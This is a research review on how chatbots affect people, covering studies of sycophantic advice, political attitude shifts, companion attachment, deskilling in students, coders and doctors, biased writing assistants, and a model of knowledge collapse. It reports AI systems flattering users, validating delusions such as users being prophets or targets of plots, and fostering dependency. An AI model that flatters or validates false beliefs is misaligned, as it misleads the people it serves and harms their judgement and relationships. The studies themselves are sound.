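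The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot in an eight-turn chat. Compared with people who got a non-sycophantic chatbot, those who got a sycophantic one ended up more convinced that they had been in the right, by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 0.5 points. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. In those experiments, it made no detectable difference whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI, or whether its tone was warm or machine-like.

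One explanation is that flattering replies keep people thinking about themselves. In an exploratory analysis in a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view.

The comparison makes it hard to tell what causes the harm. In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with the Reddit community that the person was in the wrong, so the measured effect combines the effects of praise and criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of praise by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In their experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest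 that much of the harm may come from leaving out criticism that someone needed to hear.

Flattery has a similar effect on political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 Americans hold short conversations with chatbots, mostly about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.0 points, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). Chatbots that disagreed with people made their attitudes 2.3 points less extreme than those of a control group that had talked about cats and dogs.

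These shifts are smaller than the effects of chatbots designed to persuade, but they move people further towards what they already thought. The sycophantic chatbots did this mainly by presenting facts on one side of the issue, while their validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A developer could therefore remove the validation without removing most of the effect on people's opinions. People also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones were highly biased, so they were unlikely to discount the one-sided facts.

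The researchers had instructed these chatbots to be sycophantic, and ordinary ones may be milder. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found, in an experiment with 557 people, that a chatbot's default behaviour inflated people's confidence and hindered discovery about as much as deliberate sycophancy did. Agência FAPESP reported that Brazilian researchers tested 21 models and found that all of them shifted their answers towards the user's political leaning to some degree.

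### Several weeks with a chatbot

A single flattering conversation may not matter much if friends and family soon contradict it. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had no chatbot, and the others had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. These conversations covered personal matters in which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

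People who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral chatbot, but this difference was small and the result was exploratory. They did not spend less time with others, and their intellectual humility (roughly, how open they were to being wrong) did not change. The researchers think a chatbot's effortless understanding makes friends seem less understanding by comparison. In an earlier experiment, people who had just talked with a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

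In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. On average, people became very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so these changes could have come from holidays or the time of year.

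Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones, by about 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. The heaviest users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than light users who had started at the same level. However, the researchers did not choose how long each person talked, and some people may have talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly.

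Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B represents text internally as numbers, and the researchers found a direction *v* in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking or claiming to have feelings. Adding *λv* to the numbers makes the model friendlier when *λ* is positive and more distant when *λ* is negative. Each of the 2,028 participants talked with one of five versions, with *λ* between −1 and 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

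People with friendly versions of the chatbot felt more understood by it than people with distant versions did, by 10 points out of 100, and sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, but their emotional and social health was no better. The friendly chatbots lifted people's mood after each conversation, though this effect shrank over the month.

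About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependency. The researchers estimated that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly chatbot instead of a distant one. The figure was one in 11 when the friendly chatbot also discussed emotional topics and the distant one discussed politics. That rate is worrying for a product with millions of users, though the pattern falls well short of addiction.

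Attachment was strongest when *λ* was about 0.5, and the friendliest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models became steadily more relationship-seeking over that period. The median 2025 model behaved like Llama with *λ* at about 0.28. If companies keep making chatbots friendlier during a delay, attachment could rise for a while before the friendliness starts to put users off.

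### Harmful patterns in real conversations

Trials can't easily show how often serious harm occurs, because it is rare and researchers try to prevent it. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations gives a better idea. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, judgements of value or actions. The most common severe type involved beliefs and occurred in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude told users that they were right about plots against them, or that they were prophets or gods. Claude usually validated what the user already believed and seldom invented falsehoods. The beliefs often grew more elaborate as the conversation continued.

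The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health or society, and below 1% in those about software development. At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases among them.

These rates are per conversation, so it is unclear how many people they represent. Severe cases are probably concentrated among vulnerable people who return to the same beliefs again and again. If so, they affect far fewer people than if they occurred at random, in which case someone who had three conversations a day would have a 57% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.99924¹⁰⁹⁵). This concentration would be terrible for the people affected but would have less effect on the values of a whole society.

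The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgements. Finding no distorted value judgements is weak evidence that none occurred, because someone whose values have shifted may never notice or mention it. In user-rated conversations, potentially harmful patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be the models, growing trust in AI, or a change in who submits ratings.

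### What a good companion could do

Some people have nobody else to talk to, or find it easier to tell a chatbot about a problem than a doctor. Fang and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness over short periods and helped prevent suicide. About a third of people in industrialised countries experience loneliness, so even a small benefit to each could add up to a lot. The four-week trials could have missed a large benefit to a lonely minority, because they recruited from the general population and mostly compared one kind of chatbot with another.

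A chatbot could also help people rehearse hard conversations. Marta could practise apologising to her sister, with the chatbot playing the sister and objecting to her excuses. None of the trials above tested this, and some people use chatbots in nearly the opposite way. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages, sent them almost unchanged and came back for the next one, sometimes over a hundred times in a conversation. The messages got these users through the exchange but gave them little practice at speaking for themselves.

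The case for patient moral advice is stronger. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to make amends after talking with a non-sycophantic chatbot than after talking with a sycophantic one. Friends often take someone's side out of loyalty, but a chatbot has no friendship to lose by disagreeing. It can also explain the other person's view at any hour, as many times as necessary. However, the experiments compared the two chatbots only with each other, so they do not show whether frank advice made people more willing to make amends than they would have been without a chatbot. The political experiments show a clearer benefit, because the chatbots that challenged people made their views less extreme than those of the control group. But people thought these chatbots were biased and preferred the flattering ones.

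### From feelings to values

Loneliness and attachment may affect people's values, but they are not values themselves. The exposure argument depends on changes in things like concern for others, tolerance of disagreement and willingness to be corrected.

The evidence on concern for others comes closest to showing a change in values. Less willingness to apologise suggests less concern for the other person, and the sycophantic chatbot in the three-week trial gave more self-focused advice than the others. However, Cheng and colleagues measured only what people intended to do about one conflict, just after discussing it. Someone can refuse to apologise because a chatbot has wrongly convinced them they did nothing wrong, while still caring about the other person just as much. That would be a false belief rather than a change in values, by the distinction drawn earlier.

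People who see disagreement as bias, or expect friends to be hard work, may become less tolerant of anyone who contradicts them. But the experiments measured only reactions to particular chatbots and expectations of particular conversations. The evidence on willingness to be corrected is mixed. Short political conversations with chatbots made people more certain, but three weeks of flattering personal advice did not change people's intellectual humility.

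The friendly chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues did change one belief with moral consequences. After four weeks, people who had used them were about 5 points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI is conscious and has feelings, although most still thought it wasn't. A single conversation had no such effect. This belief would influence the builders if they have to decide how to treat AI systems, and a chatbot's friendly manner is a poor reason for holding it, whether or not it is true.

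Few studies measure any of these things for more than a few weeks. A better test would randomly assign people to frank or flattering chatbots for a year or more and observe what they did when a friend contradicted them or when they had wronged someone. Researchers would also tell participants how the chatbots differed and ask whether they approved of how they had changed. Without such a study, it is reasonable to think that flattery makes people more self-righteous in the short run, but we can only guess whether this would become part of their character.

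### Changing the models and regulating companions

Developers can make chatbots less sycophantic. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, mentions an incident that led to the rollback of a popular model. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral chatbot by having a model write a reply, then making a second call to remove any validating language. Developers could also collect ratings after weeks of use, when people have had time to tire of flattery. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial gradually warmed to the more distant chatbots, so a less ingratiating product might keep users who get past the first few conversations.

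Letting users choose a chatbot's personality would probably help less, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment picked the one that agreed with them. Labels reminding people that they are talking to an AI may not help much either, just as labels did not make the messages described earlier less persuasive.

Checking whether a fix has worked is difficult because a model could pass a laboratory's tests and still behave differently in the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports 56 long conversations that tested how ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 respond to delusional and conspiratorial ideas. The results differed greatly between the chat interface that ordinary people use and the API, the connection through which programmers and most researchers reach a model.

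Governments can also restrict the services themselves. China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to withdraw their humanlike custom agents (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). Unlike a training pause, a rule that takes companions off the market reduces people's exposure to them during a delay. It also takes them away from people who found them comforting, some of whom may turn to general-purpose chatbots instead.

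## Thinking and writing with AI

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot to help her write to the council about a plan to close her local library. The letter may be better than one she'd have written alone. But she gets less practice at building an argument, so the next letter she writes alone may be worse. And if the chatbot suggests an opinion she didn't hold, she may adopt it.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. People did this with notebooks and calculators long before chatbots, usually to their benefit. The effect of offloading to AI on reasoning during a delay depends on how good people's answers are with AI, what they can still do without it, and which beliefs they adopt from it.

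### Better answers with AI

Some of the best evidence on judgement with AI comes from medicine, where trials have compared doctors with and without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of these trials. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women, doctors with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44%. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors using software that highlights suspicious growths found adenomas, which can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without the software.

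AI helped much less when doctors had to reason their way to a diagnosis from a written case. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done better by copying its answers. The model's lead might be smaller in a clinic, where someone first has to gather the facts of the case by talking to the patient.

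Trusting the model more would raise the average score, but the model's mistakes would do more harm. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions correctly a fraction *p* of the time, and a model does so a fraction *m* of the time. If the person switches to the model's answer in a fraction *s* of their disagreements, they will be right *p* + *s*(*m* − *p*) of the time. With *p* at 70%, *m* at 90% and *s* at a third, their accuracy rises to about 77%. But on the questions the model gets wrong, their accuracy falls from 70% to about 47%, assuming they find those questions no harder than the rest.

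In one of the experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their minds 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. The AI was biased, and working with it made people's own judgements more biased.

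People can beat the formula by switching more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. Doctors seem to find this hard. Sánchez cites one experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave wrong suggestions, and another in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. He considers this evidence weaker than the evidence of benefit. The task is even harder for forecasters, who may wait months to learn which of a model's answers were wrong. The disagreements between people and language models described earlier suggest that people who know a subject well are probably better at spotting bad advice. So people who lose their skills may also get less out of AI.

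### Skills without the tool

Researchers have to test people without AI to find out whether they have learned something. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in American adults after 10 to 15 minutes. In the first of three experiments, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone got the same three problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and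 skipped 11%. There was no penalty for guessing, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

The first experiment probably overstated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. A second experiment fixed this by testing people before they had access to the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

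Lack of practice can't easily explain the reading result, because the control group had worked alone on only five more questions, too few to teach an adult much about reading. Skipped questions could account for about half of the 13-point gap, which suggests that effort fell as well as skill. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. But the loss of effort might wear off within hours, and the researchers tested people only minutes after taking the AI away.

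*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied software developers, who are closer to the people who build AI. In this trial, run through Anthropic, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz and had not finished the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill developers need to check what an AI has written. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

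Screen recordings showed large differences among the people with AI:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Let it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
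| Let it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These groups are tiny. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. But the pattern is plausible, and asking about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than handing the assistant the whole task.

Two other experiments had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game better with AI but were not reliably better afterwards, and those who did best with the AI tended to do worse without it. The people who had used AI still rated their unaided play as more successful than the control group rated its own. People who don't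 notice that their ability came from the tool have little reason to practise.

Surveys often appear alongside these experiments, but they are weaker evidence. Shen and Tamkin cite one by Gerlich, in which frequent AI users showed worse critical thinking. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, so this correlation doesn't show that AI weakened anyone's thinking. Shen and Tamkin also cite a survey by Lee and colleagues, in which office and professional workers reported making less mental effort with AI. These are self-reports, and making less effort on a task doesn't always mean losing the ability to do it.

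### Designs that preserve learning

AI can help with a task without replacing the part that teaches people something. In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% of the final problems, about the same as the control group, while those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%. The two groups had started at similar levels, but they chose how to use the AI. Bastani and colleagues instead randomised the AI's design, and Liu and colleagues report that a version of GPT-4 set up as a tutor partly prevented the harm to students' exam results.

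In the board game, players who thought aloud to the AI on at least 40% of their turns later held 1.8 more discs per game than the control group, which had never had AI. No other group clearly beat the control group. Explaining a plan before seeing the AI's answer may force people to form one, though better players may also have had more to say.

AI that protects learning is possible, but people may not choose it. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had used it mainly to get answers. In the logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it cost them less. A company that made its chatbot withhold answers would probably lose impatient users to a rival, much as a frank chatbot might lose users to a flattering one. Schools and employers have more reason to insist on AI that tutors, because they benefit from what their students and workers can do later.

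### Doctors who already had the skill

An expert who stops practising is in a different position from someone who never learned fractions. The best-known evidence on experts is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After clinics began using AI detection, doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. But the study compared two periods, and something other than AI may have changed between them.

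A longer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
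| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. Budzyń and colleagues estimated 0.69, so a loss that large looks unlikely here, although the two teams counted different things. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period and all of them were gaining experience anyway.

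Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If that explanation is right, people could recover their skills after a delay, but during the delay most would be like Budzyń's doctors, using AI for some tasks and working without it on others.

Detection software may also harm skills less than a chatbot does. It draws a box around a suspicious spot, but the doctor still has to look at the bowel and decide. The boxes may even teach doctors what to look for. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with such software did better in later examinations, though the study used past records from only six doctors.

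### Months and years of use

The longest studies of chatbots and skill observe people in ordinary life, without assigning anyone to use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* analyzes millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that were easier to hand to AI with ones that were harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. This makes it less likely that the laboratory effects vanish once people get used to the tool, though other differences between the problems could also have affected the results.

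*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A solution submitted with AI's help doesn't reveal whether the user learned from it or only copied it, so Yao checked which users got into two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit a selection process that admits people who add AI to their practice and excludes those who use it instead of practicing.

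If Yao is right, a society that kept some tests AI-free could still find skilled people after years of cheap AI, even if average skill fell. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader "knowledge sanctuaries" to keep people resilient as AI does more of the finding and checking of information. But an exam can select good programmers only if enough people are still learning to program, and no comparable exam exists for good political judgement.

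*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why these effects are hard to measure. Trials can test what people have learned, but only in small groups. Usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they could do without AI. Keeping a control group away from AI is also difficult. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's coding trial, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. If a quarter of a control group used AI as much as the group given AI, a trial would measure only three quarters of the true effect. The problem would be worse in a year-long trial.

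Multiplying the loss from a 15-minute session by the number of sessions in a two-year delay would be a mistake, because people may learn when not to use a chatbot, and most adults never use much of what they practised at school. But children's losses could compound, because someone who doesn't understand fractions will struggle with algebra. A two-year delay would affect only part of a child's schooling, while a delay of ten or fifteen years could cover all of it.

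### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Writing assistants can also change what people think without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. These people were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). They were also more likely to agree with the assistant in a survey afterwards.

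Later experiments with 2,582 people confirmed the effect on more serious issues. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, participants' reported attitudes moved towards the position of an assistant that completed their sentences. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, called this effect "the subtlest of manipulations". The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

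Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that telling people about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not protect them from the shift. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments for the same position. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves when they accept a suggestion, because attitudes tend to follow what people have written.

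This is a worse process than the persuasion described earlier. A chatbot that lists 37 claims about housing policy gives the user something to check, but someone who accepts an AI's suggested ending to a sentence may never have considered a reason for it. Marta would probably object if she learned that her view of the death penalty had changed this way. However, the experiments measured attitudes just after people finished writing. An opinion picked up without reasons might fade quickly, or it might last if the same assistant helped with every email for two years.

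Researchers had made these assistants biased on purpose, but ordinary ones also change what people appear to think. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Over 11,000 readers judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs were written with AI. Writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more privileged when they used AI. Many writers objected to such distortions but still preferred the AI's version after learning about them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions, writers accepted the models' text less often.

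Developers who follow their users' choices would therefore tend to keep the distortion. Other readers placed more trust in writers who used AI, and the texts that the AI had distorted more also persuaded them more. If many people wrote this way for years, they might come to overestimate the strength of their neighbours' views.

### How one borrowed belief leads to others

Belief offloading means forming or keeping a belief mainly because an AI system endorses it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, set out three conditions for it:

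1. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI said.
2. They reason from the belief or act on it.
3. The belief lasts, and keeps guiding what they think and do in other situations.

One of their examples is someone who asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with their partner. If the chatbot only helps with the wording, the user has offloaded a writing task. But if it also suggests that the partner was inconsiderate, the user may conclude that their partner doesn't respect them and start an argument. Months later, they may still see their partner's actions as signs of disrespect.

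Guingrich and colleagues distinguish this from delegation, where someone asks an AI to collect the arguments for and against a policy and then decides for themselves. The two are hard to distinguish in practice, because an AI that selects the arguments can influence the decision, and the person may still feel that they decided alone.

A belief adopted from an AI can also become a premise for other beliefs. Guingrich and colleagues describe someone who accepts an AI's view of which news sources are reliable and then believes what those sources report. The AI may never have mentioned most of the resulting beliefs. In the psychological model the paper uses, beliefs form a network with stronger and weaker links, so changing a central belief, such as one about whom to trust, affects many others.

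The effects of a chatbot's errors could be hard to undo. Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot has been recommending a bad news source, and fixes the problem. Users will get better recommendations from then on, but they may keep believing everything they learned from that source, and may no longer remember how they came to trust it.

The paper offers no data on how often this happens. People have also always taken most of their beliefs from others. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates or frames claims the person would not have reached alone, but a good teacher does that too. Borrowing beliefs is often sensible because nobody has time to check everything. Someone who trusts a reliable chatbot may end up with more true beliefs than someone who trusts a careless friend. The danger is in keeping a belief after good evidence against it appears.

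People may also trust a chatbot too quickly because of its manner. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) points out that when a person with nothing to gain explains something fluently and patiently, the effort involved is some evidence of knowledge and good faith. A language model produces the same signs with almost no effort. The paper speculates that sophisticated people may be more vulnerable to this than others. That would be worrying because the people building AI are among them, but nobody has yet tested the idea.

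### Calculators, search engines and moral advice

Many people expected calculators to ruin arithmetic, and it is fair to ask why chatbots are any different. Some of the effects are the same. People stop practising what a tool does for them, and Guingrich and colleagues mention evidence that people avoid memorising facts they expect to find again with a search engine. The convenience is usually worth these losses.

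But a calculator does one narrow job almost perfectly, and someone still has to decide which numbers to enter and whether the answer makes sense. A search engine takes over more, since its ranking affects what people read, but they traditionally still had to compare several pages and draw a conclusion. A chatbot can choose the sources, weigh them, state the conclusion, and reassure users who question it.

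Handing over judgement is riskier than handing over arithmetic because checking the answer takes the same skill as producing it. A shopkeeper who is bad at long division can still notice that a bill for £4,000 is absurd, but a manager who has let AI rank job applicants for five years may no longer be able to recognise a bad ranking. Judgement also has no equivalent of the multiplication tables, which anyone can use to test a calculator. In some fields, though, such as medicine and forecasting, people eventually find out who was right.

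With moral questions, they may never find out. Good advice also depends partly on what the person cares about. If Marta asks whether to move her father into a care home, the answer depends on how she weighs his safety against his independence and her own life. A chatbot that gives a confident answer has done that weighing for her, perhaps without either of them mentioning it. Guingrich and colleagues leave open whether people can offload moral commitments at all. Someone who follows a chatbot's moral advice without understanding the reasons may not have acquired a moral view. In that case, an update to the model could change how they behave without changing what they care about.

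The Hong Kong experiment and the experiments on flattery come close to testing moral advice, but they don't show what happens to someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for it every week for a year. Researchers could compare people who did this with people who talked over their moral problems with friends, or with a chatbot that asked what they thought before it answered. At the end of the year, they could give each group new dilemmas to work through without AI and check, for instance, whether people noticed everyone affected and could give reasons for their verdicts.

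## The shared stock of knowledge and ideas

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot about care homes for her father, and it recommends a good one within a minute. Without the chatbot, she might have spent weeks reading inspection reports and finding out how care funding works. She would have passed some of what she learned on to friends and perhaps corrected an out-of-date guide online. The chatbot leaves Marta better off, but her friends and the guide's later readers lose a little, and she has no reason to take their loss into account.

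A society can lose variety in its ideas, styles or opinions in the same way, which is called homogenisation. If a chatbot helps a thousand people write to the council about the library, every letter may improve, but they may all make the same three arguments. A trial that judged each letter separately would detect the improvement but not the loss of variety.

### How good advice could destroy general knowledge

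Knowledge collapse is a lasting loss of a society's general knowledge that occurs when people stop doing the learning that sustains it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, show mathematically how accurate AI advice could cause it. In their model, a new group of people faces two questions in each period: a general one that is the same for everyone, such as how a disease works, and a specific one about each person's own situation, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. In the simplest version, people benefit only if they get both right.

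When people put effort into a problem, they learn about their own situation and, as a by-product, add a little to their community's general knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants their own system to work, but a public write-up helps everyone who runs into the bug later. AI gives advice only on the specific question.

Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge (one divided by the variance of its errors) and *Y* the precision of what someone knows about their own situation. *G*(*z*) is the chance that an estimate with precision *z* falls within one unit of the truth, which counts as getting the question right. The chance of success is then *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*), where

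*Y* = *s* + *ae* + *τ*.

Here *s* is what the person knew already, *e* is their effort, *a* is how much a unit of effort teaches them, and *τ* is the accuracy of the AI's advice. General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *bNe*ₜ) + *d*.

*N* is the number of people who pool their knowledge, *b* is how much each person's effort adds to the pool, and *d* is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. Effort costs *e*^α/α, so people increase it until the benefit of a little more equals the cost:

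*a* × *G*(*X*) × *g*(*Y*) = *e*^(α−1),

where *g* is the slope of *G*. More general knowledge makes people try harder, because details are more useful to someone who understands the subject. Better advice makes them try less, because *g* falls as *Y* rises. Nobody's choice takes account of *bNe*, since one person's share of it is negligible.

As an example, let *a* = 4, *s* = 1, *bN* = 100, *d* = 0.1 and α = 1.2, and suppose AI advice arrives in a society that has reached a steady state without it. The net benefit in this table is the chance of success minus the cost of effort.

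| Accuracy of advice (*τ*) | Effort at first | Net benefit at first | Long-run effort | General question right in the long run | Long-run net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.109 | 0.70 | 0.109 | 99% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.78 | 0.040 | 97% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 84% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.91 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The most accurate advice helps people most at first but leaves them worst off in the end. With *τ* at 2, people are better off for the first six periods than they were without AI, and worse off after that. By the twentieth period, their chance of success has fallen to 48%, although the advice is still as accurate as it was at the start.

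The decline can be abrupt. In this example, general knowledge can sustain itself as long as *τ* stays below about 1.16. Just under that limit, people still get the general question right about 55% of the time in the long run, but just above it they eventually know nothing. Even when *τ* is below the limit, general knowledge has a tipping point. If a war or long neglect pushed knowledge below that point, people would find learning too unrewarding to rebuild what they had lost. Better advice raises the tipping point.

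### Limiting the advice or enlarging the community

Acemoglu and colleagues find that a regulator could improve long-run welfare by making the AI's advice less accurate. If general knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point, the best policy of the kind they consider starts by withholding the advice so that people learn for themselves again. The regulator then allows the advice but permanently caps its accuracy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls the first phase a temporary moratorium and suggests that other ways to reduce people's reliance on AI might also work.

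A limit on accuracy would be hard to defend to a patient who needed the better advice. In the example, cutting *τ* from 2 to 0.5 lowers the first group's net benefit from 0.91 to 0.78 to help people who come later. Regulators would also have to know where the tipping point was. A chatbot that taught people the general subject while answering their question might avoid the trade-off, as the tutoring version of GPT-4 partly did for students.

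In this model, a training pause would hold *τ* roughly where it was, apart from improvements companies make without new training. General knowledge would settle at a lower level during the delay if existing systems were below the limit, but would keep falling throughout the pause if they were above it. A deployment restriction that took AI advice off the market would work like the moratorium.

Larger and better-connected communities always help in the model, because each person's effort reaches more people, but they don't help very much. If ten times as many people pooled their knowledge in the example, the limit on *τ* would rise only from about 1.16 to about 1.81. Connection may also have costs that the model leaves out. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) simulates people who exchange arguments and update their beliefs rationally. When they mostly talked to people like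 themselves and could pass on a lot of information, they still learned something on average, but much less than they could have. So it probably matters whether a forum connects people who know different things.

### What would overturn the result

A self-reinforcing collapse requires people to cut their effort drastically when learning becomes less rewarding. Specifically, α must be below 1.25, which means halving the reward for effort cuts effort to less than a sixteenth of its previous level. Such a large drop seems implausible for doctors, who have to pass exams whatever AI can do, but more plausible for volunteers who answer strangers' questions online. If effort responds less than this, AI still erodes general knowledge, and very accurate AI can still do more harm than good, but any knowledge that remains can grow back.

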